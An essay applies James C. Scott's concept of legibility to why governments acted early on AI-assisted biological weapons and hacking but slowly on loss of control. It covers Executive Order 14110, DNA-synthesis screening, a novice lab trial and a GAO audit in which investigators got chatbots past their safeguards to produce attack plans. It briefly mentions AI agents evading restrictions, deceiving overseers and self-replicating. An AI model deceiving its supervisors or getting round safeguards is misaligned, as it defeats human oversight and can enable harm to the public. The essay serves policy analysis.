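# State Legibility and AI Risk: Which Dangers Governments Notice and Why

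## James C. Scott's idea of legibility and how it applies to AI risk

The American political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott (1936–2024) used "legibility" to mean the degree to which an administration can describe something in the standard categories it uses to record and act. A numbered plot in a land register is more legible than an understanding among neighbours about who may graze a goat there. Scott developed the idea to explain how states came to know the societies they ruled, and how they often damaged them. It may also help explain why governments built offices and rules for some AI dangers before others. From 2023 onwards, they quickly took up the possibility that AI would help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, but they were slower to take up the possibility that people would lose control of AI systems.

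According to the legibility explanation, governments notice the AI risks that fit the agencies, laws and lists they already have, and overlook those that do not. If so, a danger's priority depends less on how bad it would be than on whether an existing office has a way to record it.

These dangers come mainly from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Developers and government institutes study them through capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, often whether it can help with something dangerous. An evaluator might ask a model to troubleshoot a laboratory procedure, or set it to work on a mock computer network and record how far it gets. Many evaluations fall under the heading CBRN, short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, which soldiers and emergency planners used to classify weapons and hazards long before anyone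 applied it to AI.

Loss of control has no such history, and published definitions of it differ on many points. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, a press release of 21 September 2026 from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines it as a situation in which "humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI ...". The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts to report on AI outside the military domain. Depending on how strictly one reads "reliably", the definition can cover anything from an agent that evades its restrictions for a weekend to a system that nobody can ever switch off. The panel published the definition with its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which gives no estimate of how probable severe loss of control is or when it might happen. The panel does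 not take this uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

### The forest, the land map and the surname

Scott arrived at the idea of legibility while trying to understand why states so often treat people who move around as enemies, including nomads, runaway slaves and the hill farmers of Southeast Asia. In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott (1998) recounts how he came to see the forced settlement of such people as an attempt to make them easier to tax, conscript and keep from rebelling. He describes the premodern state as half blind. It knew little about its subjects' wealth, their harvests, where they lived or even who they were, and it had no common measure into which it could translate what it did know. Much of early modern government then looked to him like a long effort to fix this through state simplifications, which are standard records that, like abridged maps, keep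 only the features an administration needs.

Scott's model case is scientific forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, which he summarised in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010). Princes wanted revenue from the crown forests, so their officials reduced each forest to one number, the yearly income it could yield in timber and firewood. Foresters marked out representative sample plots and defined five size classes of tree. They estimated the timber in a tree of each class using the geometry of a cone, then counted the trees of each class on the plots. From these counts and some assumptions about growth, they drew up tables showing the most wood that woodcutters could take each year without depleting the forest.

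The tables left out anything that earned the crown no money. They had no column for the foliage that peasants used for fodder and thatch, the twigs they used for bedding and kindling, the bark and roots they made into medicines, the sap they tapped for resin, or the fruit and nuts they ate and fed to their animals. They also left out grasses, mosses, birds, insects, and all other animals except the large game that aristocrats hunted.

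The foresters went beyond counting and replanted the forest to match their tables, with Norway spruce or Scotch pine, all of one age, in straight rows with the underbrush cleared away. Crews could now manage it by a few simple rules, and merchants could buy uniform logs. For nearly a century the new forest gave steady yields at low cost, and German forestry became the world standard. Then growth fell steeply. A single species of a single age was vulnerable to disease and storms. Clearing the litter and dead wood had driven out the insects, birds and mammals that help to build soil, and the trees had been living on fertility stored by the old forest. The foresters paid heavily for fertilisers and pesticides, and tried to reintroduce some of the animals by hand. For decades their own figures had given them no reason to doubt the method, because they had stopped counting the things that were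 failing.

The land-tax map, which Scott calls the cadastral map, simplifies property. Under customary tenure, several people could hold different rights in the same ground. One family might crop a strip during the growing season, the whole village might graze it after the harvest, and the shares might change as households grew. The villagers understood these arrangements well, but a tax collector from elsewhere could not, and they had good reason to mislead him. He needed to know which plot it was, who held it and how much the holder owed, so the map recorded those facts and left out the seasonal, shared and shifting rights.

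Besides leaving out detail, the map creates the system of tenure it claims to describe, Scott writes, "through its ability to give its categories the force of law". The person recorded as holding a plot could now shut others out, and those whose rights had not been recorded had nothing to show a court. *In a State's Eye*, a review of the book in Reason, adds that land remained as complicated as before, but the burden of dealing with the complication moved from the tax collector to the people who worked the land.

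Surnames show the same process applied to people. Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had no permanent family name. In the village a given name was often enough, and when it was not, neighbours added a trade, a father's name, a place or a personal trait. These additions usually died with the person who bore them. In 1427 the Florentine state attempted a census, the *catasto*, to list every inhabitant's name, wealth, residence, land and age so that it could raise money and men. Households declared a second name more often where the state had more reach, from a tenth in the countryside to a fifth in the smaller towns and about a third in the city. The Tuscans knew what the census was for, and Scott attributes its failure largely to their foot-dragging.

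Later states succeeded, and in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries Western governments made a permanent surname a condition of citizenship. Neighbours could no longer learn about a man from his surname as they had from his by-name, since a man called Smith might not work metal. But officials who had never met him could now link him to his parents, property and tax record, and call him up for the army. Fixed surnames caused nothing like the collapse of the spruce forest. People lost a little local character in their names and some freedom to hide, but gained a legal identity that a court in another town would recognise.

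### Practical knowledge and the conditions for disaster

Standard records often leave out knowledge as well as things. Scott calls this knowledge metis, a Greek term he took from the classicists Marcel Detienne and Jean-Pierre Vernant. It means practical, local knowledge that is hard to write down in standard form. One of his examples is the advice to plant maize when the oak leaves are as big as a squirrel's ear, which colonists in New England credited to a Native American named Squanto. A printed calendar gives one date for a whole region, but oak leaves respond to that year's spring in a particular valley. The rule therefore adjusts to local conditions, but only for somebody who knows the trees. Another example, closer to managing hazards, is Red Adair's crew, which travelled the world putting out fires at oil wells. Oil companies paid them whatever they asked, because each fire behaved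 differently and hardly anybody else had fought enough of them to judge what to do.

Scott calls standard records and other simplifications "the unremarkable tools of modern statecraft", and he credits them with making public-health measures and relief for the poor possible. He argues that disasters such as Soviet collectivisation, the Great Leap Forward in China and the compulsory villages of Tanzania require four conditions together. The state must have the means to order nature and society administratively, as in the forest. Its planners must hold what Scott calls a high-modernist ideology, an overconfident faith that science and technology entitle them to redesign human life. The state must be authoritarian, willing and able to use its full power to carry out the design. And civil society must be too weak to resist. In the book's third chapter, *Authoritarian High Modernism*, he counts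 three elements because he combines the administrative ordering and the ideology. By either count, a land register in a country with courts, newspapers and elections falls well short of the conditions for disaster.

The economist Brad DeLong raised an objection that matters for applying Scott's theory to new subjects. DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, admired Scott's book but read it as the last stage of the Austrian school's long campaign against central planning. The Austrian economists, above all Friedrich Hayek, held that no central office can collect the scattered knowledge that prices convey. If Scott's theory is essentially the same as theirs, the idea of legibility adds little, and the lesson is simply to leave more to markets.

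In his Cato Unbound essay, Scott argues that large-scale capitalism imposes grids and uniformity as much as any state does. For a capitalist, simplification must be profitable, and Scott thinks the profit motive may produce an even narrower view than the Prussian foresters had. In the same debate, the political theorist Jacob Levy (2010) reads Scott as departing from Hayek because the planners he describes do not accept their ignorance. They rearrange the world until they can know it, and often learn much of what they need for their purposes.

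These answers seem sufficient. Ignorance alone would not explain why the replanted forest worked for nearly a century, or why the land map became accurate once judges enforced it. Both answers also matter for AI. The companies that build frontier models are large organisations that decide for themselves what to measure. And a government that has no category for a danger today can create one, so officials can make an illegible danger legible.

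### From taxpayers to hazards

Scott wrote mainly about how states make their people and land legible in order to tax and rule them, and he mentions hazards only in passing. At the end of the second chapter of his book, he cites the US Centers for Disease Control, whose network of sample hospitals allowed it to discover toxic shock syndrome, Legionnaires' disease and AIDS. Such knowledge, he says, lets officials intervene early in epidemics. But the agency already had the job of looking for disease, and governments had no comparable body watching for dangers from AI, so his conclusions don't transfer directly.

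The largest difference between Scott's cases and hazards is motive. The prince already wanted the timber money, and legibility was his means of getting it. With a hazard, we need to explain why a government wants to look at all. Scott's theory covers what an administration records once it has a purpose. The legibility explanation adds that existing categories also influence which purposes an administration takes up. This relies on a separate assumption that officials will more readily accept a new problem if they can handle it through an existing office, law or form, because creating a new one takes time, money and political effort. The assumption is plausible, but Scott's examples of forests and land maps provide no evidence for it.

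The trees and taxpayers in Scott's examples existed before states counted them, whereas severe loss of control over AI has not happened. Officials therefore have no cases to survey and must decide whether to act on experiments, partial incidents and arguments about more capable systems.

In Scott's history, the people a state governs often benefit when it cannot see them, and local elites deliberately kept their communities opaque to resist demands from above. But nobody is protected when a hazard escapes official notice. Two passages in the Cato Unbound debate are therefore closer to the subject of AI risk than most of Scott's book is. In one, Scott imagines a driver bleeding after a crash on a Connecticut road. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several other nearby towns have their own Durham Roads. An ambulance dispatcher could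 not find the driver from these names, but could from "Route 77." In the other passage, DeLong argues from late Roman history that a state cannot protect localities it cannot see. Both passages treat legibility as a condition of protection, and the legibility explanation depends on it in that role.

Finally, the American, British and European governments that wrote AI rules between 2023 and 2026 faced courts, a press and organised opponents, so Scott's four conditions for disaster were mostly absent. In their case, the failure to look for is neglect of a danger that their categories leave out, rather than the ruinous grand designs Scott described.

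Much of Scott's argument still applies to AI. What an administration records still depends on its purpose, and a category with legal force still changes behaviour, sometimes in ways its designers would regret. Scott's example is the French tax on doors and windows, which assessors could calculate by walking round a house and counting. Peasants responded by building and renovating houses with as few openings as possible, and by Scott's account the damage to their health lasted more than a century. Any simple official measure of AI danger would give developers a similar reason to adjust, including the compute threshold, a number of computing operations used in training above which a model falls under a rule. Scott's idea of metis, or practical knowledge gained through experience, also applies. The people who train and test frontier models presumably learn to recognise odd behaviour before they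 can specify it, as Adair's crew did with fires, and a reporting form will include only part of what they know.

Writers have so far connected Scott to technology policy only loosely. In the 2010 debate Timothy B. Lee, a scholar of information technology policy, applied Scott's ideas to patents and copyright, which he thought could transfer wealth from ordinary people to those closest to the state. In the discussion of AI safety the computer engineer Wei Dai sorts problems into legible and illegible ones, meaning roughly whether company leaders and policymakers can readily understand them. Scott uses the term differently. A minister may understand loss of control and still have no department, budget line or legal power that covers it. Writers who mix the two senses can explain almost any outcome, because they can call a danger legible if a government acts on it and illegible if it does not.

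### Six features of a hazard

To avoid that circular reasoning, one has to say in advance what makes a hazard legible, in terms an outsider could check without knowing how the government responded. This section uses six features, a working list based on Scott's examples but not drawn up by him.

| Feature | A hazard has it when | What it allows officials to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | a public body has the legal duty to prepare for the hazard and answer it | pass the problem to someone who must take it |
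| Statute | a law in force already covers the hazard or the conduct behind it | act without waiting for a legislature |
| List | the hazard stands on an official roster, such as a schedule of dangerous substances | follow the procedure that goes with the entry |
| Responsible actor | officials can identify a person or organisation behind the harm | deter, supervise or punish |
| Precedent | the same thing, or something close to it, has happened and left a record | plan from a past event |
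| Accepted measure | specialists agree on a quantity or test that tracks the danger | set a limit and check compliance |

Several of these features closely resemble ones Scott describes. The accepted measure serves the same purpose as the foresters' size classes. The responsible actor resembles the taxable landholder, since tax offices and prosecutors both need a single name to put on the file. Whether officials can identify a responsible actor depends heavily on how they word their definitions. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (July 2026), the writer Eryk Salvaggio argues that the definition of AI in the UN panel's preliminary report avoids any mention of the people who develop and train the models, and that governments which adopt it will inherit the omission. In its September brief, the panel partly answers this criticism by tracing misaligned goals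 to the way developers train AI agents. But the panel also stresses that no human directed the individual steps in the incident it examined, a break-in by AI agents that summer. An official could read the brief and hold the developer, the software or nobody responsible.

In the brief, the panel declines to estimate the probability of severe loss of control, so an agency that ranks hazards by likelihood has no figure to use. The panel also observes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Precedents may therefore exist but be scattered among companies and governments that do not pool their records, much as the inhabitants of a Tuscan village knew things about it that the registrar could not find out.

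The explanation predicts that dangers with more of the six features will receive earlier and firmer official action. Action here means that a government names the danger in a binding text, gives a particular body a duty concerning it, or pays for testing. The explanation would be weaker if a danger with almost none of the features received binding rules early, or if officials took no action for years on a danger with nearly all of them.

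Government attention can itself produce the features that make a hazard legible. Once a legislature becomes worried about something, it passes a statute and appoints an agency, and the hazard will look legible to later observers. The fair procedure is therefore to score each hazard as it stood before governments took up the AI version of it, which for most purposes means the beginning of 2023. The six features also do not vary independently. One law may create the agency, the list and the penalties together, so five features are not five separate confirmations. Hazards with only some of the features can be more informative than hazards with all or none.

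In a 1999 review, the political scientist David Laitin called Scott's *Seeing Like a State* magisterial but complained that its evidence was selective and that Scott made little effort to weigh cases against his thesis. A writer with all of history to draw on can always find another example that fits. Applying Scott's idea to AI risk could lead to the same mistake. The AI cases from 2023 to 2026 are few, and most come from a handful of rich governments that watched one another closely, so they cannot show statistically whether legibility explains which dangers governments notice. They can still provide evidence against that explanation, provided that the dangers governments did act on, including some that no office was clearly responsible for, get as much scrutiny as the ones they neglected.

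## Biological weapons: a danger with a list, a statute and agencies in charge

By the start of 2023, biological weapons already had five of the six features of a legible hazard in the United States. Officials had a list of dangerous agents, laws covering them, agencies with duties under those laws, a kind of culprit to look for and a past attack to plan from. They lacked the sixth, an agreed way to measure how much a chatbot would help an attacker, and much of the later argument has been about how to measure this.

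### How the list came about

The select agent list names the roughly sixty viruses, bacteria, fungi and toxins that federal officials consider most dangerous to people, animals or crops, including the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. In 1995 an Ohio man with white-supremacist connections bought plague bacteria by mail from a supplier of laboratory cultures, and prosecutors could convict him only of fraud. Congress responded in 1996 by telling the Department of Health and Human Services to list dangerous agents and control their shipment.

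The 1996 law covered transfers but not possession. When somebody posted anthrax spores to newsrooms and two senators in the autumn of 2001, federal officials had no complete register of the laboratories that held the bacterium. The letters killed five people and made seventeen others ill. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, which Congress passed in 2002, requires any laboratory that possesses, uses or transfers a listed agent to register. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the programme together, and the FBI vets the people who want access. The register resembles Scott's land map because officials can use it to look up who holds each listed agent.

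The attack also led to new spending. The Department of Homeland Security began its BioWatch programme in 2003, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. BioWatch uses air collectors and laboratories to give early warning of a biological attack.

The anthrax letters, however, are a poor precedent for AI. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army microbiologist who had worked with anthrax for years, whereas fears about chatbots mostly concern people without such training. Ivins died in 2008 before he could stand trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The letters showed officials that a biological attack could happen in the United States, but gave them no reason to think an amateur could carry one out.

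### Tests for chatbots and checks on DNA orders

When capable chatbots appeared, officials could ask whether one might help somebody make a listed agent. The government already controlled these substances, and the FBI was already responsible for finding anyone who misused them. Testers could also investigate the risk by questioning a model directly. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gave agencies several tasks related to biology, and developers wrote their own capability evaluations, mostly as written exams. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an American organisation that evaluates AI models.

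Federal AI policy still covered biological risks after Trump replaced Biden. In the *2025 AI Action Plan*, Trump's officials boasted of rescinding Biden's order and told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. But they kept biosecurity measures and assessments of national security risks.

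Officials also had a physical checkpoint in the companies that make custom DNA, which laboratories routinely order by sending a sequence. The health department first issued guidance on screening these orders in 2010, according to *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a page from ASPR, the department's preparedness office. Gammack's *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes screening from a supplier's side. The company compares each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack calls the arrangement largely an honour system, in which a supplier that skips the checks may win the order.

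The White House science office based its 2024 screening framework on the lists of controlled agents, so a "sequence of concern" was roughly one that matched an agent already under federal control. Suppliers could choose their own screening software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's guide to the framework. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to replace the framework within 90 days. They issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

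The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy's terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, run orders through screening software that NIST has verified, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of worrying sequences and test the suppliers itself. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

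The rule does not cover privately funded laboratories or individuals, and NIST's duties depend on funding from Congress. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill that the Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026. The bill would make screening compulsory for suppliers generally, but by November neither it nor a parallel House bill had become law. Sixteen years passed between the first voluntary guidance and a rule with penalties. Existing categories drew early government attention to biology but did not lead to quick regulation.

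The attention also had causes other than the categories. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the screening policy's momentum to a rare agreement between the parties on national security, support from industry and a series of biosecurity incidents. Suppliers who already screen want their competitors to bear the same cost. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed an open letter in June 2026 asking for mandatory screening. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* notes that the burden falls mainly on the DNA companies, so the AI developers were supporting a remedy that would cost them little.

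### A trial at the laboratory bench

For the first few years of this policy-making, nobody had published a large test of whether chatbots help beginners do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

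For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked independently in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with goals but no instructions for reaching them. The main outcome was whether they completed three core tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus not known to cause disease. The judges did not know which group had submitted each result.

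| Share completing the three core tasks | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by specialists and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group finished. With so few successes, the internet group's small advantage means little. Active Site, which ran the trial, acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could change the result. The figures are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of the internet group's to AI raising it to more than two and a half times that rate. Had AI doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few completions would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

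The separate tasks looked somewhat better for AI. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 79.7 against 62.5 per cent, and statistically significant. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

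Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks (the three core ones, a preliminary exercise and a later measurement) in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lay between 0.74 and 2.62. AI therefore most likely helped modestly, though it is still quite possible that it did not help at all. This estimate is weaker evidence than the main outcome, because the team registered that outcome in advance and added the pooled analysis afterwards.

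According to the paper, mid-2025 models did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex laboratory work, though they brought a modest benefit. The paper gives two reasons not to treat this result as a worst case. The models were improving, and some participants may not have learned to use them well. The trial was also easier than a real attack, which would require obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

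One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR, reports that the result surprised most specialists and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. He also says that such evidence quickly becomes outdated. Preparing and running the trial took a team of four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. He proposes running trials about twice a year.

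SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, and the think tank RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models often gave wrong advice, and that advice from 2026 models was more accurate. If the disappointing result was partly due to bad advice, newer models could help more, and the trial is least informative about the models people now use. Companies have meanwhile continued to develop tests that don't require novices to do lab work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a set of 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. A high score would not show whether a person with poor technique could finish the work.

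### Thresholds and the order of events

AI developers act on weaker evidence than a trial would supply. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has a "High" level for models that could meaningfully help a novice create known biological or chemical threats. The next level, "Critical", includes helping an expert develop a dangerous new threat. In the 2025 version, OpenAI explains what that means by comparison with the CDC's top class of biological agents, so a private company used a government category to define its own limit. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology and applied the matching safeguards, according to the system card, a report published with the model in February 2026.

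Anthropic's thresholds also separate known weapons from new ones. In "System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5" (June 2026), the company wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The trial is consistent with this, because it studied beginners using models about a year older. But this assessment is the company's judgement of its own product, and METR's writer expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run than one with novices.

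Official attention to AI and biological weapons therefore came years before the best public evidence, and the trial's disappointing result did not reduce it. Nine months after publication, the White House adopted a stricter screening policy. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money. The legibility explanation would predict this, since the danger already fitted the categories. But governments also have good reasons to act before they have proof when the possible harm is a pandemic. DNA screening would be worth having even if chatbots were useless, because it also stops a trained biologist with bad intentions. METR's writer wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. The trial still counts against any claim that governments chose biology because the evidence for it was unusually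 strong.

### What a list leaves out

A new pathogen is not on any list when it first appears. SARS-CoV-2, the virus behind Covid-19, was not a select agent when it began to spread in 2019. AI may add to this difficulty by helping scientists design sequences that resemble nothing in nature. According to Hindustan Times, Stanford University and the Arc Institute have reported using AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. These viruses pose no threat to people, but screening software that looks for resemblance to known pathogens would be less reliable against a dangerous design of that kind, a point Gammack also makes about most current systems.

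The 2024 framework was due to require suppliers, from 13 October 2026, to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, whether or not they match a listed agent. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not published the guidance it had promised. A clerk or a computer can check an order against a list, but judging what an unfamiliar sequence would do takes a biologist and often an experiment.

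Lists of agents also omit the practical skill needed to work with them, which Scott calls metis. The need for this skill might explain some of the trial's results. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because beginners learn handling and technique better by watching. Some people find this reassuring because they think a chatbot cannot teach manual skills. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports both views. Very few beginners finished, but more than half of those without AI managed the cell culture, which the investigators had expected to be difficult for the untrained.

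Defenders of screening reply that a design harms nobody until somebody makes it, so DNA orders remain the best place to intervene. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call DNA synthesis an outstanding chokepoint. They work for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that also helped to pay for the trial. By 2030 they want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want the rules to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. A screening regime must therefore keep some of its workings hidden, whereas the foresters and tax officials Scott describes gained by making the world easier to read.

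The defenders seem right that a list lets a government act on known agents now, at modest cost, and that officials can revise it. But a list does less against agents that are not on it. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*, quotes the Johns Hopkins biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall, who calls screening necessary but only one measure among many. She wants more spending on vaccines and on preparing hospitals for pandemics, whether natural or deliberate. Such preparations do not depend on predicting the right pathogen.

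### An audit with an imagined attacker

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) assumed the same kind of malicious user in a test whose results it released on 18 November 2026, although it did not test biology. That spring, its investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and asked for help with a bombing or an attack on the electricity grid. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the requests triggered safeguards on every platform, but the investigators got past them with common techniques, and each chatbot produced a feasible plan in under 12 hours. GAO said that the information was not new, but that the chatbots had assembled it in hours where a person might need weeks or months.

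The test had no comparison group. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic questioned whether the test showed any advantage over an ordinary internet search, and that GAO replied that measuring this was outside its scope. GAO also acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The test showed that a determined user could get past the safeguards of the time, which is a different finding from the one Hong and colleagues sought. No one has yet measured how much worse off the public is because of the chatbots.

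Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO to examine how people could use commercial AI maliciously. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) notes that the work departed somewhat from the office's usual reviews of government functions. Her request determined much of the framing, so the absence of loss of control doesn't show that the auditors had considered and dismissed it. But Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of technology, told Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that "this isn't AI coming for us." He described the danger as AI making it easier for people to do terrible things to each other. An attack plan is also well suited to an audit, because the auditor can ask a bomb-squad commander whether the device would work. Nobody has a comparable record of judging whether an AI system would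 escape human control.

Some legislators want to extend the biological model to loss of control as well. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes a framework from Senator Mark Kelly under which NIST and other agencies would set hazard levels for AI, much as the CDC sets biosafety levels for laboratories. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to publish them. Biosafety levels specify physical things such as airflow, doors and protective clothing, for organisms that microbiologists can grow and study. For loss of control, the agencies would first have to agree on what to measure.

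## Executive Order 14110: three dangers in one definition

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, which can draw on powers Congress has already granted and which the next president can cancel. Biden's order covered subjects as varied as visas and hospital software, and one of its definitions listed CBRN weapons, hacking and loss of control together. The order is a good test of the legibility explanation because the same officials wrote about all three dangers on the same day, so neither the date nor the party in power can explain any difference in how the order treated them.

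### The wording of the definition

*Executive Order 14110* (Biden, 2023) applied the term "dual-use foundation model" to a class of large, general-purpose AI models. "Dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses. To qualify, a model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and be useful in many settings. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. A model that met these criteria still qualified if its developer added safeguards.

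The definition gives three examples of such risks. A model might help people make or use CBRN weapons by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts". It might enable "powerful offensive cyber operations" by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. Or it might permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Because "such as by" introduces the list, other serious risks could also bring a model within the definition.

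The weapons and hacking examples both involve a person who wants to do harm and a model that helps. The control example mentions no such person. It most naturally describes a model that misleads the people supervising it, but the words would also cover a company that used a model to hide its conduct from a regulator. An agency would have had to decide which meaning applied before it could act on this example, whereas the Department of Homeland Security already knew what a chemical weapon was.

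The definition still counts against a strong version of the legibility explanation, in which officials cannot notice a danger outside their categories. By October 2023, White House staff had noticed loss of control and listed it alongside weapons and hacking. The remaining question is what they asked agencies to do about each danger.

### Tasks and deadlines

Section 4 of the order contains most of the safety work. The table lists the main tasks related to the three dangers. Its dates are calculated from the number of days the order allowed for each task.

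| Danger | Body responsible | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Defense | commission a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity | 27 February 2024 |
| CBRN weapons | Homeland Security | evaluate how people could misuse AI to make such weapons, and report to the president with recommendations | 27 April 2024 |
| CBRN weapons | White House science office | write a framework for screening synthetic DNA orders | 27 April 2024 |
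| CBRN weapons, energy and infrastructure threats | Energy | plan and develop tools to test whether models produce dangerous output | 26 July 2024 |
| Hacking | Commerce | propose rules making cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models with potential for cyberattacks | 28 January 2024 |
| Hacking and other infrastructure risks | agencies that oversee critical infrastructure | assess the risks AI poses in their sectors | 28 January 2024, then yearly |
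| Hacking | Treasury | publish advice for financial institutions on AI-specific cyber risks | 28 March 2024 |
| Hacking | Defense and Homeland Security | complete trials of AI that finds and fixes flaws in government software | 27 April 2024 |
| Evasion of human control | none | none by name | none |
| Any dual-use model | Commerce | require developers to report safety tests and security measures | 28 January 2024 |
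| Any dual-use model | Commerce, through NIST | write guidelines for testing models | 26 July 2024 |

Most of these bodies already did similar work. The Treasury dealt with banks, and the Energy Department ran the nuclear weapons laboratories. Biden told the Energy Department to use existing solutions where it could. Some smaller tasks followed the same pattern. NIST had to start work on tests of harmful capabilities, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity. A council of federal data officers had to write guidelines for checking whether government datasets could help somebody build CBRN weapons or "autonomous offensive cyber capabilities". Here "autonomous" describes a kind of cyberattack, so the worry was still about an attacker.

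Biden also mentions human oversight elsewhere in the order, but in a different sense. He wanted hospitals to consider appropriate human oversight of AI output, and he wanted people who were denied public benefits by an automated system to be able to appeal to a human reviewer. In both cases a person checks a decision about a patient or a claimant, and Biden does not address whether the system would resist being checked.

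The lack of an attacker cannot fully explain the gap. Biden also gave the Department of Health and Human Services a year to set up a safety programme for clinical errors caused by AI. The programme was to work with existing Patient Safety Organizations, develop a common way to identify these errors and specify a central repository for tracking them. Nobody intends a clinical error, but hospitals already had organisations for recording mistakes and a health department to report to. A danger without an attacker could therefore get an official task if there was already an agency for it, but the control danger, which also lacked an attacker, had no such agency.

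### The duty to report test results

The reporting rules are the strongest evidence that agencies were told something about control. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to have the Commerce Department collect information from developers of dual-use models. The companies had to report their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for a system's flaws.

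The order defines red-teaming broadly enough to include "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", which can occur without any malicious user. Until NIST wrote its testing guidelines, Biden wanted companies to report any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation".

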